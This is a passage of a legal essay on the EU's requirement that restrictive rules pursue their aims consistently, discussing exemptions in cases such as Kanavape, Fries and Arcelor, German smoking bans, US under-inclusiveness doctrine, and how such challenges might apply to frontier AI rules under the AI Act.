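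In *Gerhard Fuchs and Peter Köhler v Land Hessen* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that Hesse's retirement law was not incoherent merely because it let prosecutors work until 68 in certain cases. Exceptions can undermine a law when they are so broad that they produce a result contrary to its aim, but an extension that depends on the needs of the service and ends at 68 still leaves most posts free for younger lawyers. Germany was also gradually raising the retirement age from 65 to 67 elsewhere in its civil service, but that alone did not make Hesse's law incoherent. The Court took a similar view of reform in the gambling judgment of April 2026.

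The Court accepted a much larger exemption in Commission v Austria (2011), although Austria lost the case. To reduce nitrogen dioxide pollution, Tyrol had banned lorries over 7.5 tonnes from carrying certain goods, including waste and stone, on a stretch of motorway in the Inn valley. The ban exempted lorries loading or unloading in the surrounding area. Austria meant the ban to shift long-distance freight to the railway, which is rarely practical for short journeys, so the exemption was consistent with that aim even though a local lorry pollutes the valley as much as a similar one passing through. Applying the ban to local lorries could even have lengthened their trips by making them drive to a rail terminal. The Court therefore accepted that the ban was suitable despite the exemption.

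Austria lost on necessity because it had not shown that milder measures, such as a permanent speed limit of 100 km/h, would have been inadequate. A good reason for exempting local traffic could not make up for that failure.

### Kanavape: caution about one product but not its substitute

Kanavape was an electronic cigarette whose liquid contained cannabidiol (CBD), a compound found in hemp. Unlike tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the compound that makes cannabis intoxicating, CBD has no recognised psychoactive effect. The French company Catlab launched the product in 2014 with CBD from the Czech Republic, where the producer had lawfully extracted it from whole hemp plants. France allowed commercial use of only the plant's fibre and seeds. Because CBD is mainly in the leaves and flowers, the Ministry of Justice concluded in a circular that companies could not lawfully extract it.

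France's medicines agency tested cartridges on the market and always found THC below the legal threshold, although the CBD content varied significantly. In January 2018 a Marseille court nevertheless gave Catlab's two former directors suspended prison sentences of 18 and 15 months and fined them €10,000 each. They appealed, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence asked the Court of Justice whether France could prohibit the product.

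In *B S and C A* (2020), usually called *Kanavape*, the European Court of Justice first had to decide whether CBD was a narcotic. People who market narcotics outside strictly controlled medical and scientific channels cannot rely on free movement, so if CBD had been one, the consistency of the French ban would not have mattered. A literal reading of the 1961 United Nations drugs convention suggested that it was, because the convention covers cannabis extracts and the producer had used the flowering tops. The Court instead read the convention in light of its purpose of protecting health. The available scientific data did not show that this CBD had any psychotropic or harmful effect, so the Court held that it was not a narcotic and that the rules on free movement of goods applied.

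France then had to justify its ban. Much of what the Court said about this favours a cautious government. A state has particularly wide discretion where the science on a substance that consumers use is uncertain (paragraph 86). Under the precautionary principle, it may act without waiting for full proof that a risk is real and serious (paragraph 90).

To rely on the principle, the state must identify the possible harm to health and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research (paragraph 91). If the studies are inconclusive but real harm is likely should the risk materialise, the state may adopt restrictive measures, provided they are objective and non-discriminatory (paragraph 92). Purely hypothetical concerns are never enough. Because a marketing ban is the most restrictive obstacle to trade, the alleged risk must also appear "sufficiently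 established" on the latest data available when the state adopts the ban (paragraph 88).

At the hearing in Kanavape, it emerged that the French ban apparently did not affect synthetic CBD, which had the same properties and could serve as a substitute. The Court held that this would indicate that the legislation "was not appropriate for attaining that objective in a consistent and systematic manner", as quoted in JD Supra's *CJEU landmark ruling confirms that CBD is not a narcotic drug*. According to the Court's press release, reproduced by EUbusiness, the ban would be inconsistent "if that circumstance were proved", which the French court had to verify. The Court left open the possibility of a CBD ban that was consistent and had enough scientific support, although Kanavape is often remembered as ruling that member states may not ban CBD.

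Scientific uncertainty could not justify France's different treatment of plant-derived and synthetic CBD. If CBD has an undiscovered effect on the liver, it will have that effect whether it comes from a plant or a laboratory, so caution about the molecule is a reason to restrict both forms. To defend the distinction, a state would need to identify a risk from the plant rather than the molecule, such as traces of THC. The medicines agency's tests would have made that difficult to argue, at least against Kanavape.

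This reasoning is weaker when the exempted activity differs from the restricted one in ways that might affect the risk. Suppose a state restricts one food additive but allows a chemically different one, and has limited data suggesting that the first is harmful and none about the second. Under the precautionary principle, it can probably restrict the first, as long as it has assessed the risk properly. Natural and synthetic CBD were unusually easy to compare because they were apparently the same substance. Few challengers will be able to point to an exempted activity so similar to the restricted one.

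France could have removed the inconsistency by banning synthetic CBD as well, but it would still have had to show that CBD presents a real risk. According to EUbusiness, the national court had to ensure that the alleged risk was not purely hypothetical, but the Court did not require France to prove that CBD was as dangerous as a narcotic. The French authorities responded to the ruling by stressing that precaution could still justify restrictions on CBD products, subject to convincing scientific evidence. Allen & Overy's *French interministerial mission on drugs MILDECA reacts to CJEU Kanavape judgment* reports that they also called for a common European approach.

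### A different meaning of consistency

The European Commission uses the word "consistency" differently in its Communication on the precautionary principle (2000). There, consistency is one of several criteria for precautionary measures, and it means that a measure should be comparable in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete. This is meant to stop regulators from treating a poorly understood risk much more harshly than a similar one they understand well.

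In Kanavape, the Court compared France's treatment of natural CBD with its treatment of synthetic CBD. Under the Communication's criterion, the comparison would be with France's treatment of other substances that have similar possible effects and on which the research is complete. A ban on every form of CBD would pass the Court's test, since it would exempt no substitute, but it might still be inconsistent with French rules for better-known substances that are at least as harmful.

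A national restriction must meet the consistency requirement to be lawful, whereas the Communication is a policy document that guides the Commission's own work. Courts in principle examine each restriction separately, as in Stoß, so a company cannot defeat a national law merely by showing that the state regulates some other hazard less strictly. A comparison with another field may still help show that a measure is excessive, but that is mainly an argument about necessity.

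### Five questions to ask about an exemption

The table compares the outcomes on consistency alone, so Commission v Austria appears as a success for the state.

| Case | Aim | What the state left out | Consistent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporación Dermoestética | Public health | Local television | No | Italy gave no explanation |
| Attanasio | Road safety, health, environment | Existing stations | Doubtful | Same danger, no plan to move them |
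| Petersen | Safety of patients | Private practice | No | Broad, permanent, same risk |
| Petersen | Finances of the scheme | Private practice | Yes | No cost to the scheme |
| Petersen | Openings for young dentists | Private practice | Yes | No effect on panel places |
| Apothekerkammer | Reliable supply of medicines | Heirs, hospitals, branches | Yes | Time limit, different customers, supervision |
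| Fuchs and Köhler | Balance of ages | Some prosecutors up to 68 | Yes | Narrow and tied to the needs of the service |
| Commission v Austria | Clean air | Local lorries | Yes | Rail unsuitable for short trips |
| Kanavape | Public health | Synthetic CBD | Apparently not | Same properties, usable as a substitute |

The Court has not laid down a checklist for exemptions, but five questions account for these results:

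1. What is the aim of the restriction?
2. Does the exempted activity pose a comparable risk to that aim?
3. How large is the exemption?
4. Does a separate reason explain it?
5. Is it temporary or supervised?

A judge has to settle the restriction's aim before comparing risks. Older private dentists pose the same risk as older panel dentists if the aim is to protect patients, but they pose no risk to the finances of the public scheme. If the exempted activity poses no comparable risk, the state has little more to explain about the exemption. Otherwise, the exemption's size, the reason for it and any limits on it matter.

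The Court judges the size of an exemption by how far it could reach, and doesn't insist on figures. In Petersen, the exemption for practice outside the panel scheme was too broad because any dentist could use it. The Court accepted the 20-year exception because Germany described exactly who could use it and nobody contradicted the description. A government that knows an exemption is small should therefore say so and explain why it will stay small.

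The separate reason need not be related to the restriction's aim. Pensions for East German dentists did not improve patients' dental health, and an heir's property rights do not improve the supply of medicines. Some reasons are not acceptable, however. The European Court of Justice holds that purely economic reasons cannot justify restricting a fundamental freedom, and it would be odd if a state could justify an exemption by the need to protect existing businesses when it could not defend the restriction itself on that ground.

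Time limits and supervision both reduce the harm an exemption can do, and the Court may accept either, depending on the circumstances. Heirs could run a pharmacy for only 12 months and needed a qualified pharmacist throughout. Pharmacists could keep their branches indefinitely, under conditions that preserved most of the ownership rule's protection. An exemption is easier to defend if other controls still address the same risk in the exempted activity, though a control that is not enforced would presumably not count.

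None of these factors is always necessary. Tyrol's exemption for local lorries was large and permanent, but the Court accepted it because of how the ban was meant to work. It is also unclear how the Court would treat an exemption that has a strong reason behind it but is broad enough to undo most of a restriction's benefit, because the exemptions it has accepted were mostly small or had little effect on the aim.

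The cases also leave some doubt about how much an exemption must undermine a restriction's aim before the restriction fails. In Hartlauer, it was enough that the exempted group practices could have the same effects as the clinics and that Austria had not adequately explained the exemption. In Petersen and in Fuchs and Köhler, the Court asked whether the exceptions led to a result contrary to the law's aim. This test seems more favourable to the state, especially where a small exempted group poses the same risk per person as everyone else. Hartlauer may be explained by the fact that its exemption had no obvious limit, but a lawyer challenging an exemption would still cite it.

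### The duty to check in advance

The EU has turned part of this case law into a duty for legislators. The Proportionality Test Directive (Directive 2018/958) requires member states to assess the proportionality of new or amended rules that restrict access to a regulated profession, or its practice, before they adopt them. Under Article 7, they must consider the nature of the risks and whether the proposed rule genuinely reflects its objective in a consistent and systematic manner and so "addresses the risks identified in a similar way as in comparable activities".

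The directive therefore covers the aim, which the state must identify, and the comparison of risks. It does not list an exemption's size, separate justification, duration or supervision as individual criteria of consistency. A government that finds that a comparable activity is subject to lighter rules still needs the case law to decide whether it may keep the difference.

The phrase "comparable activities" is wide enough to include activities that the state regulates under a different law. This makes the test somewhat closer to the Commission's Communication than one limited to exceptions within a single statute. But the activities must still pose comparable risks, so a ministry drafting rules for physiotherapists would not have to study the rules for architects.

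The directive applies only to regulated professions, which a person may practise only with particular qualifications, and not to restrictions on products or companies in general. Member states must accompany a proposed rule with an explanation detailed enough for others to assess whether it is proportionate, and must support their reasons with evidence, including figures where possible and relevant. The main practical effect is that a government following this procedure has to think of its reasons for an exemption before anyone sues. Italy seems not to have done this for either cosmetic surgery advertising or service stations.

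## Does an incomplete rule really fail to serve its aim?

Several of the restrictions that failed on consistency probably did some good. Italy banned advertisements for cosmetic surgery on national television but not on local channels, and some viewers must have seen fewer of them as a result. A rule that reduces a harm a little is suitable in the everyday sense of the word, so it seems odd for a court to call it unsuitable because of what it leaves out.

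Part of the answer is that an exemption can be evidence of three different faults:

- The rule does not work, because the exempted activity cancels out what the rule achieves.
- The state has some other aim than the one it gives in court.
- The law treats like cases unequally, burdening one group for a harm that it lets another group cause.

The European Court of Justice uses the suitability test to consider whether a rule works, whether its stated aim is genuine and whether it treats people unequally. But a law can have a false stated aim or treat people unequally and still reduce the harm in question. These questions also require different evidence. To show that a rule does not work, a challenger needs facts about how people respond to it. Preparatory papers can reveal a false aim, as they did in Gambelli. To show unequal treatment, it may be enough to compare two activities, as the Court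 compared clinics and group practices in Hartlauer.

Mathisen (2010), in *Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures Restricting Free Movement*, distinguishes consistency from coherence. A measure is consistent if the state lets nothing counteract its objective, and coherent if it makes sense as a means to that objective. Germany was inconsistent in this sense when it let private companies expand slot machines, because this worked against the state monopoly that was supposed to curb addiction to betting.

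Lazio's minimum distance between service stations had a different problem. It exempted old stations indefinitely, which made it hard to understand as a road safety measure, so it lacked coherence. The old stations did not counteract the rule, since any danger they posed was the same as before.

Mathisen argues that neither idea adds a new test. Both belong to the usual review, in which a measure must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that its burden is not excessive compared with its benefit. Mathisen concludes that courts may often have to accept some inconsistency, and that consistency can help governments by making even quite restrictive measures easier to justify. The gambling judgment of April 2026, which accepted a complete ban on online slot machines, fits this conclusion.

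### A gap limits the benefit, but displacement can reverse it

Suppose an activity causes 100 units of harm a year, 80 from businesses that a new rule covers and 20 from businesses that it exempts. The rule halves the harm from the covered businesses, to 40. If nobody moves into the exempted field, total harm falls to 60. Covering every business would have cut it to 50, so the incomplete rule achieves four fifths of the reduction that a complete one would.

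Displacement changes the result. Let r be the share by which the rule cuts the harm of the businesses that stay under it, here one half. Let d be the share of the covered activity that moves to the exempted field, and let k be how harmful that activity is once it gets there, compared with before the rule. The activity that stays then causes 80 × (1 − d) × (1 − r) units of harm, and the activity that moves causes 80 × d × k. The rule stops helping when these two amounts add up to 80 again, which happens when

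d = r / (k − 1 + r).

If activity in the exempted field is twice as harmful (k = 2), the rule stops helping once a third of the covered activity has moved there. The businesses that stayed then cause about 27 units of harm, those that moved cause about 53, and those that were always exempt still cause 20. The total is back at 100, and any further movement makes the rule worse than no rule.

The table gives total harm for other cases, always with a rule that halves the harm it covers.

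| Share that moves | Half as harmful there (k = 0.5) | Equally harmful (k = 1) | Twice as harmful (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A quarter | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| A third | 60 | 73 | 100 |
| A half | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 60 | 100 | 180 |

When the exempted activity is exactly as harmful as the restricted one, people switching to it can make the rule useless but not harmful. Kanavape was roughly such a case. If every buyer had switched to synthetic CBD, the French ban would have protected nobody, but it would not have put anyone at greater risk.

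The German monopolies in Stoß were potentially worse, because a player who switched from sports betting to the more addictive slot machines was worse off. In the April 2026 case, a slot machine player who switched to sports betting moved to a less dangerous game, so the exemption could even help.

The formula leaves out the 20 units that the exempted businesses caused at the start. They affect how much good the rule can do, but not the point at which displacement cancels that good. That point depends on how much activity could move and how harmful it would then be. An exemption that almost nobody uses today can therefore be more dangerous than a large one that is closed to newcomers. This supports the Court's habit of judging an exemption by its potential reach, as it did with private dentistry in Petersen.

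A stricter rule can still reduce total harm when more activity moves to the exempted field. If the rule cuts harm from the activity it covers by 90% instead of 50%, and the exempted field is again twice as harmful, the rule reduces total harm until 47% of the activity has moved. A rule that cuts harm by only 10% stops reducing the total at 9%. But a stricter rule also gives businesses more reason to move, so a legislature can't assume that tightening the rule will solve the problem.

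Displacement may have mattered in Hartlauer too. The clinic company could hardly have turned into a group practice, but its potential patients could have gone to one. A large group practice that drew the same patients away from contracted dentists would have harmed Austria's planning as much as a clinic would. The Court did not put it this way, but this is probably the best argument that the Austrian law was ineffective rather than merely unfair.

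### A catastrophe that any of five developers could cause

The calculation above suits harms that add up, such as gambling debts or traffic accidents. It suits less well a catastrophe that one actor could cause alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each have some chance of causing the same catastrophe over a given period, and that their chances are independent. If developer i has the chance pᵢ, the probability that at least one of them causes it is

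1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

The symbol Π denotes the product of the five developers' chances of not causing it. If every developer has a 10% chance of causing it, the total risk is 41%. A rule that cuts this chance to 1% for four developers but exempts the fifth lowers the total to 13.5%. Covering the fifth as well would lower it to 4.9%. The incomplete rule still removes about two thirds of the original risk.

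The result is worse if the exempted developer is the most dangerous one. If that fifth developer has a 30% chance and each of the others has 10%, the total starts at 54%, and cutting the four to 1% lowers it to 33%. The total can never go below 30%, however safe the other four become. Cutting them further, from 1% to 0.1%, would lower it by only about 2.5 percentage points, while bringing the fifth developer down to 1% would lower it by nearly 28. After a certain point, almost all the remaining benefit comes from applying the rule to the exempted developer.

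Still, the rule covering only the four developers does not fail. It removes more risk than a rule covering only the dangerous one, which would leave a total of 35%. And if staff and customers moved to the exempted developer to avoid the rule, that developer would have to become much more dangerous to cancel the benefit. In the first example, the fifth developer's own chance would have to rise from 10% to about 38.5% before the total returned to 41%.

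Real developers copy each other's methods, so their accident risks are probably not independent, which would change the totals. The probability that someone causes the catastrophe still can't be lower than the probability that the most dangerous developer does.

An exemption by itself therefore limits what a rule can achieve, but the rule normally does more harm than good only if it drives activity into the exempted field. A court that strikes down a restriction without evidence of such displacement usually has to rely on doubts about the state's aim or on unequal treatment. It may also give up a real benefit, as in the 100-unit example, where removing the rule would raise harm from 60 back to 100.

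### The German smoking bans

A legislature that expects courts to strike down partial restrictions may decide to regulate everyone or nobody. Germany's constitutional judges argued about this in a case on smoking bans. Their judgment applied the German constitution, not EU free movement law, but it also required a legislature to act consistently.

*Constitutional complaints in "ban on smoking" cases successful* (2008), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its judgment of 30 July 2008, describes a dispute over two smoking bans. Baden-Württemberg had banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and discotheques from August 2007, and Berlin followed in January 2008. Both let pubs and restaurants provide a separate smoking room. Two small pubs, in Tübingen and Berlin, had only one room each. Their owners said about 70% of their customers smoked, and the ban would put them out of business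 while larger competitors could go on serving smokers.

The judges ruled for the pubs by six votes to two. The majority held that the legislatures could have banned smoking in every pub, because passive smoking endangers life and health. But the two states had chosen to protect health less vigorously, out of regard for publicans and smokers, and they had to "carry through this decision consistently". If they relaxed the ban for pubs with a spare room, they could not impose it in full on the smallest pubs when that threatened the owners' livelihoods.

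Rossi's essay on inconsistent legislation, *Inkonsequente Gesetzgebung* (2012), explains this with a pair of scales. The legislature was entitled to give health a weight of 10 kilograms. By allowing smoking rooms it had, in the majority's view, given health a weight of only 7, and it then had to use that same weight when balancing health against the interests of small pubs.

The majority did not doubt that the bans protected non-smokers. It objected on grounds of proportionality in the strict sense, whereas the European Court of Justice decided Hartlauer on suitability.

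The German ruling meant that a ban that hurt publicans more would have been safer in court. In August 2008 the same judges upheld Bavaria's ban, which JURIST's *Germany constitutional court upholds Bavaria smoking ban* (2008) described as the strictest in the country. Rossi gives a second example, from tax law. Germany had largely withdrawn tax relief for travel to work but kept it from the 21st kilometre onwards, and the constitutional court struck the change down as contradictory. Rossi argues that this objection would not have arisen if the legislature had abolished the relief altogether.

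The immediate remedy in the smoking case instead reduced protection. The judges gave both states until the end of 2009 to choose between a complete ban and a fairer partial one, and kept the existing bans in force in the meantime. But they exempted pubs of up to 75 square metres that had no separate room, served no prepared meals, excluded anyone under 18 and put up a sign at the entrance. They thought this would weaken protection only slightly, since most customers of such pubs smoked anyway.

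Judge Bryde dissented because he saw no sign that the legislatures had traded health against business. He thought they wanted to guarantee non-smokers at least one smoke-free main room in every pub, and allowed exceptions only where that guarantee still held. If they had not managed this perfectly, it was for them to decide what to do about it.

Judge Masing also thought the partial bans were basically sound, though he wanted provisions to ease the transition for pubs in hardship. He compared the case to environmental law, where the state does not exempt small firms because compliance is harder for them. He disagreed that a complete ban would be lawful. He argued that banning smoking in separate rooms is unnecessary when those rooms already protect non-smokers, and that it risks paternalism. His approach made the partial ban close to the only lawful one, whereas the majority's approach made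 it the most open to legal challenge.

*Folgerichtiger Nichtraucherschutz* (Cornils 2008) largely sided with the dissenters. It argued that a closed smoking room keeps smoke away from non-smokers, so the legislature had not lowered their protection by allowing one. On this view, the majority's reasoning relied on a drop in weight from 10 kilograms to 7 that never happened. Cornils also objected that the constitution, not the legislature, determines how much weight a fundamental right carries.

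Cornils would have treated consistency as a matter of equality, as the majority did for discotheques. Baden-Württemberg had denied discotheques smoking rooms because their air was especially polluted and young people might copy each other. The court replied that the pollution did not matter if the smoking room was closed off, and that the state could protect young people by banning smoking rooms only in discotheques that let them in. An equality test would have shown an obvious difference between small pubs and larger ones, because everyone in a one-room pub breathes the smoke, while non-smokers in a larger pub with a separate smoking room do not. Cornils concluded that the legislature could probably have treated the two differently.

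This seems right, and the smoking-room exemption would probably also have survived a comparison of risks like the one in Hartlauer. The German majority reached a different result because it considered how heavily the ban burdened each pub as well as how much danger each pub posed.

Hamburg's experience only partly supports the all-or-nothing worry. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) recounts that Hamburg's original 2007 law allowed smoking rooms in both pubs and restaurants. After the 2008 judgment, Hamburg wrote another partial rule instead of banning smoking completely or giving up. The new rule allowed smoking rooms in pubs but not in restaurants. The court found that this breached the guarantee of equality, and let restaurants have smoking rooms until Hamburg changed the law. The legislature was evidently willing to risk another partial rule, but litigation had again led to more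 places to smoke.

German constitutional law was once more relaxed. Rossi describes two decisions from 1959. In one, the court accepted that the state could combat the misuse of medicines by restricting where shops sold headache tablets, even if it did not restrict advertising. This was perhaps not entirely consistent, but it was not arbitrary. In the other, the court upheld an age limit for midwives and held that equality did not require the state either to drop the limit or to extend it to doctors who delivered babies. Half a century later, in Petersen, the European Court of Justice was stricter about a similar gap in the age limit for dentists.

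### Under-inclusive speech laws in the United States

The US Supreme Court has faced the same problem in free speech cases. When a state restricts speech because of its content, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Speakers often object that such a law restricts too little because it leaves out other speech that does the same damage.

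That objection succeeded against a California law that banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), the US Supreme Court majority found that any effects the studies had shown were small and no different from those of other media, such as Saturday morning cartoons, which California had not restricted. The court therefore called the law "wildly underinclusive" and doubted whether the state was pursuing the interest it claimed rather than disfavouring certain speakers. The law also let minors play the games if a parent or an uncle approved, which fitted poorly with the claim that the games were dangerous.

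The same objection failed four years later. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge in Florida, sent voters a letter asking for contributions of $25 to $500. Florida prohibited judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, so that people would trust judges' impartiality. But it allowed their campaign committees to ask, and let candidates write thank-you notes to donors. Williams-Yulee argued that these practices damaged public confidence just as much. The Florida courts reprimanded her and ordered her to pay $1,860 in costs.

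In the US Supreme Court's *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), Chief Justice Roberts upheld the ban and explained that a gap in a law may suggest its stated aim is not the real one. The city of Hialeah, for example, had banned ritual animal sacrifice in the name of public health and animal welfare but did not restrict much other conduct that harmed both. A gap may also show that a law does not advance its aim. One state had prohibited newspapers, but not electronic media, from naming juvenile defendants, which did little to protect the defendants' privacy. That law resembles Italy's ban on clinic advertising.

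Roberts added that the constitution sets no "freestanding" limit on under-inclusiveness. A state may begin with its most pressing concern. A gap becomes a problem when the state leaves out something that affects its interest "in a comparable way". He thought a personal request from a judicial candidate put more pressure on a donor than a request from a committee. He refused to make Florida choose between banning all fundraising in judicial elections and banning none.

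Roberts also observed that the rule had no exceptions. This is true if one describes it as a ban on personal requests for money, but the committees are a very large exception if it is a rule about fundraising for judges. Many arguments about gaps depend on how broadly one describes the rule. Austria could have said that its needs test covered every dental clinic, but the European Court of Justice looked at all large providers of dental care and so saw an exemption.

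Some American writers doubt that the approach is stable. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* argues that the court relaxed its tailoring test to uphold Florida's rule, with likely effects well beyond campaign finance. Calvert, in *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment*, calls the doctrine slippery. The doctrine lets lawmakers address a harm in small steps, but a law whose step is too small to reduce the harm may be struck down for failing to advance its aim.

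In the American cases, a gap in a rule is a warning sign, and the court goes on to ask what explains it. EU law makes consistency itself a condition of suitability, but the practical difference is smaller than this stricter wording suggests, because the comparable effect Roberts looked for is much the same as the comparable impact the European Court found in Hartlauer. However, Roberts was more willing to work out for himself why Florida had drawn the line where it did, whereas the European Court left it to Austria to explain its rule.

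### Asking for reasons instead of completeness

The best reply to the all-or-nothing objection is that a court can require a state to explain an exemption without requiring it to regulate everything. Germany, for example, kept its pharmacy law with all its exceptions. Rossi describes an older line of German cases in the same terms, in which a legislature that departed from its own principles had both a duty and an opportunity to justify the departure.

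Mulder (2018), in *Unity and Diversity in the European Union's Internal Market Case Law*, defends the European Court of Justice on similar grounds. The Court expects a national system of protection to be transparent, systematic and internally coherent. A state that meets this standard can largely decide for itself how much protection to provide and how. On this reading, the consistency requirement governs how a government makes its choices.

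In the invented example of the five developers, a state that exempted the fifth would have to give a reason, perhaps that another authority already supervised that developer closely. It would not have to prove that the exemption was harmless, which would be impossible if the developer had a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe. The court could ask for a better explanation if the exempted activity was more dangerous than the restricted one or if others could easily move into it, because in those cases an exemption can defeat the whole rule.

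Mulder acknowledges that standards of good governance may influence the substance of policy after all, because policies built around the market may be easier to administer and to defend in court. Exemptions can be affected in a similar way, since a government can use figures to defend a threshold based on size or risk, but may struggle to explain one that reflects local custom or a long-standing bargain between interest groups.

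The reply is weakest for political compromises. Legislatures often exempt a group because the bill would not pass otherwise. If there is little displacement, the compromise is plainly better than nothing, and legislators are sensible to vote for it. But a court would probably not accept a lack of votes as a reason for the exemption, since it has nothing to do with the risk or with any interest worth protecting. The government's lawyers then have to find another justification, and one invented afterwards may not help if the court insists on the actual reason, as in Petersen.

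Such laws do face pressure to restrict everything or nothing, but a court can reduce that pressure through its choice of remedy. In 2008 the German judges kept the smoking bans in force for 17 months because striking them down at once would have left non-smokers with no protection.

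## Could the requirement be used against AI rules, and what would follow?

How a company can challenge an AI rule over its exemptions depends on who made the rule. If a member state did, the company can invoke free movement law and the consistency requirement as the Court applied it in Hartlauer. If the EU did, the Court reviews the rule under the Charter of Fundamental Rights and general principles of EU law such as equal treatment and proportionality, and is usually much more lenient. No court or scholarly work appears to have applied the consistency requirement to frontier AI, so the best guide is cases about steelworks, tobacco and airline pilots.

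### How much room is there for national rules?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates most of this area. According to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. Where EU legislation regulates a matter exhaustively, the Court assesses a national rule under that legislation instead of the treaty freedoms. If France required a licence to sell a frontier model, a developer's best argument would be that the Act already sets out what providers must do before they put such a model on the market, and the developer might win without mentioning exemptions.

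The consistency requirement matters for whatever the Act leaves to the member states, and it is not yet clear how much that is. A state might, for example, use planning or energy law to stop commercial data centres from hosting very large training runs. If a court accepted that the Act allowed this, the state would have to justify the restriction in the usual way. If the state had exempted equally large runs at state-owned data centres, it would also have to explain why those were less dangerous.

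Freedom of establishment belongs to companies formed under a member state's law and based in the EU. An American developer would therefore normally have to rely on it through a European subsidiary.

### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

Any provider of a general-purpose AI model must, with some exceptions, keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate models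 below the threshold.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus amendments of 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are separate from the rules for models.

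Developers do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. The Act is therefore neither a licensing scheme nor a pause, and some of the earlier case law would apply only to those stricter measures. In Hartlauer, the Court objected to vague criteria because Austria required authorisation in advance, an objection that would apply to a licence for frontier models but not to a duty to test them. In Kanavape, the Court required a sufficiently established risk, but the case concerned a marketing ban, which is closer to a prohibition or a pause than to the Act's present duties. Displacement is also a more plausible objection to a pause, because a company barred from training a model has a stronger reason to move to an exempted field than one that must write a safety report.

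### Fries: an age limit for commercial pilots

The Court applies the consistency formula to the EU's own rules. An EU regulation bars pilots from commercial flights once they turn 65, and pilots aged 60 to 64 may fly commercially only in a crew with other pilots who are all under 60. Werner Fries, a captain at Lufthansa CityLine who also trained other pilots, turned 65 in October 2013. The airline stopped employing him at the end of that month, two months before his contract ended, and he sued for the two months' pay. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice whether the age limit breached the Charter's rules on age discrimination and the freedom to choose an occupation.

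According to *ECJ 5 July 2017, case C-190/16 (Fries), Age discrimination*, a summary in the journal European Employment Law Cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the age limit could be appropriate only if it reflected a genuine concern to attain its aim in a consistent and systematic manner. The regulation let pilots over 65 go on flying non-commercially, but the Court accepted this exemption. The Court's press release, *The age limit of 65 years laid down in EU law* (2017), explains that commercial aircraft are technically more complex and that commercial flights affect more people. Advocate General Bobek had gone further, agediscrimination.info reports, and thought the exemption made the rule more proportionate because different rules applied according to a hierarchy of risks.

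A 70-year-old flying three friends in a light aircraft is presumably about as likely to fall ill at the controls as one flying an airliner, and often has no co-pilot to take over, so each passenger on the exempted flight may be in more danger. The Court evidently cared about how many people one accident could harm. It had been stricter in Petersen, where Germany could not justify an age limit for dentists on grounds of patient safety because older dentists could still treat private patients.

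Fries should make it easy to defend the AI Act's lighter treatment of small models. The provider of a model above the threshold gains little by pointing out that smaller models also make dangerous mistakes, as long as the EU could reasonably believe that a more capable model can cause greater harm. The judgment is less useful for defending an exemption that covers models as capable as the restricted ones.

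Fries also argued that no scientifically proven medical data showed that pilots over 65 posed an increased danger on commercial flights. The Court replied that the legislature had broad discretion and could take precautions before the risk became fully apparent, provided that it relied on objective data. The legislature did not have to examine every pilot individually. The Court gave particular weight to international aviation rules that set the same age limit after extensive professional debate. Frontier AI has no equally settled international standard, so the Commission would have to rely more on its own evidence.

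### Arcelor: starting with some polluters

The EU's emissions trading scheme, launched in 2005, required steelworks to hold a permit and surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, but exempted aluminium and plastics producers. Steelmakers in the Arcelor group asked the French authorities to repeal the decree that applied the scheme to them, and went to court when they got no answer. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, observed that the exempted industries emitted the same gases and made materials that partly competed with steel. It asked whether the EU directive breached the principle of equal treatment, which prohibits the legislature from treating comparable situations differently without an objective justification.

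In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted the first half of the steelmakers' argument. It held that all these industries were comparable, because any emission of greenhouse gases can contribute to dangerous climate change (paragraph 34). Steel's far higher emissions did not matter for this purpose. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission denied that the scheme put steelmakers at a disadvantage, but the Court held that a burden on a company's legal position counts as a disadvantage even if the company does not lose money (paragraph 44). A frontier developer could rely on paragraph 44 against the AI Act's duties, although they are lighter than a licence or a pause.

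The steelmakers lost because the Court found the difference in treatment justified. It accepted that the EU may build a new and complex system step by step and learn from experience (paragraph 57). The chemical sector, which included plastics, had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the whole scheme, so including it from the start could have overwhelmed the authorities. The steelmakers replied that 96 chemical sites produced nearly 59% of the sector's emissions and that the EU could have covered only those. The Court rejected these figures because one site could contain several installations, so they did not show how many installations produced those emissions.

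The exclusion of aluminium was harder to explain. These are the direct emissions that the parties cited from a study the legislature had used:

| Sector | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | In the scheme at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 174.8 | Yes |
| Chemicals, including plastics | 26.2 | No |
| Non-ferrous metals, including aluminium | 16.2 | No |
| Pulp and paper | 10.6 | Yes |

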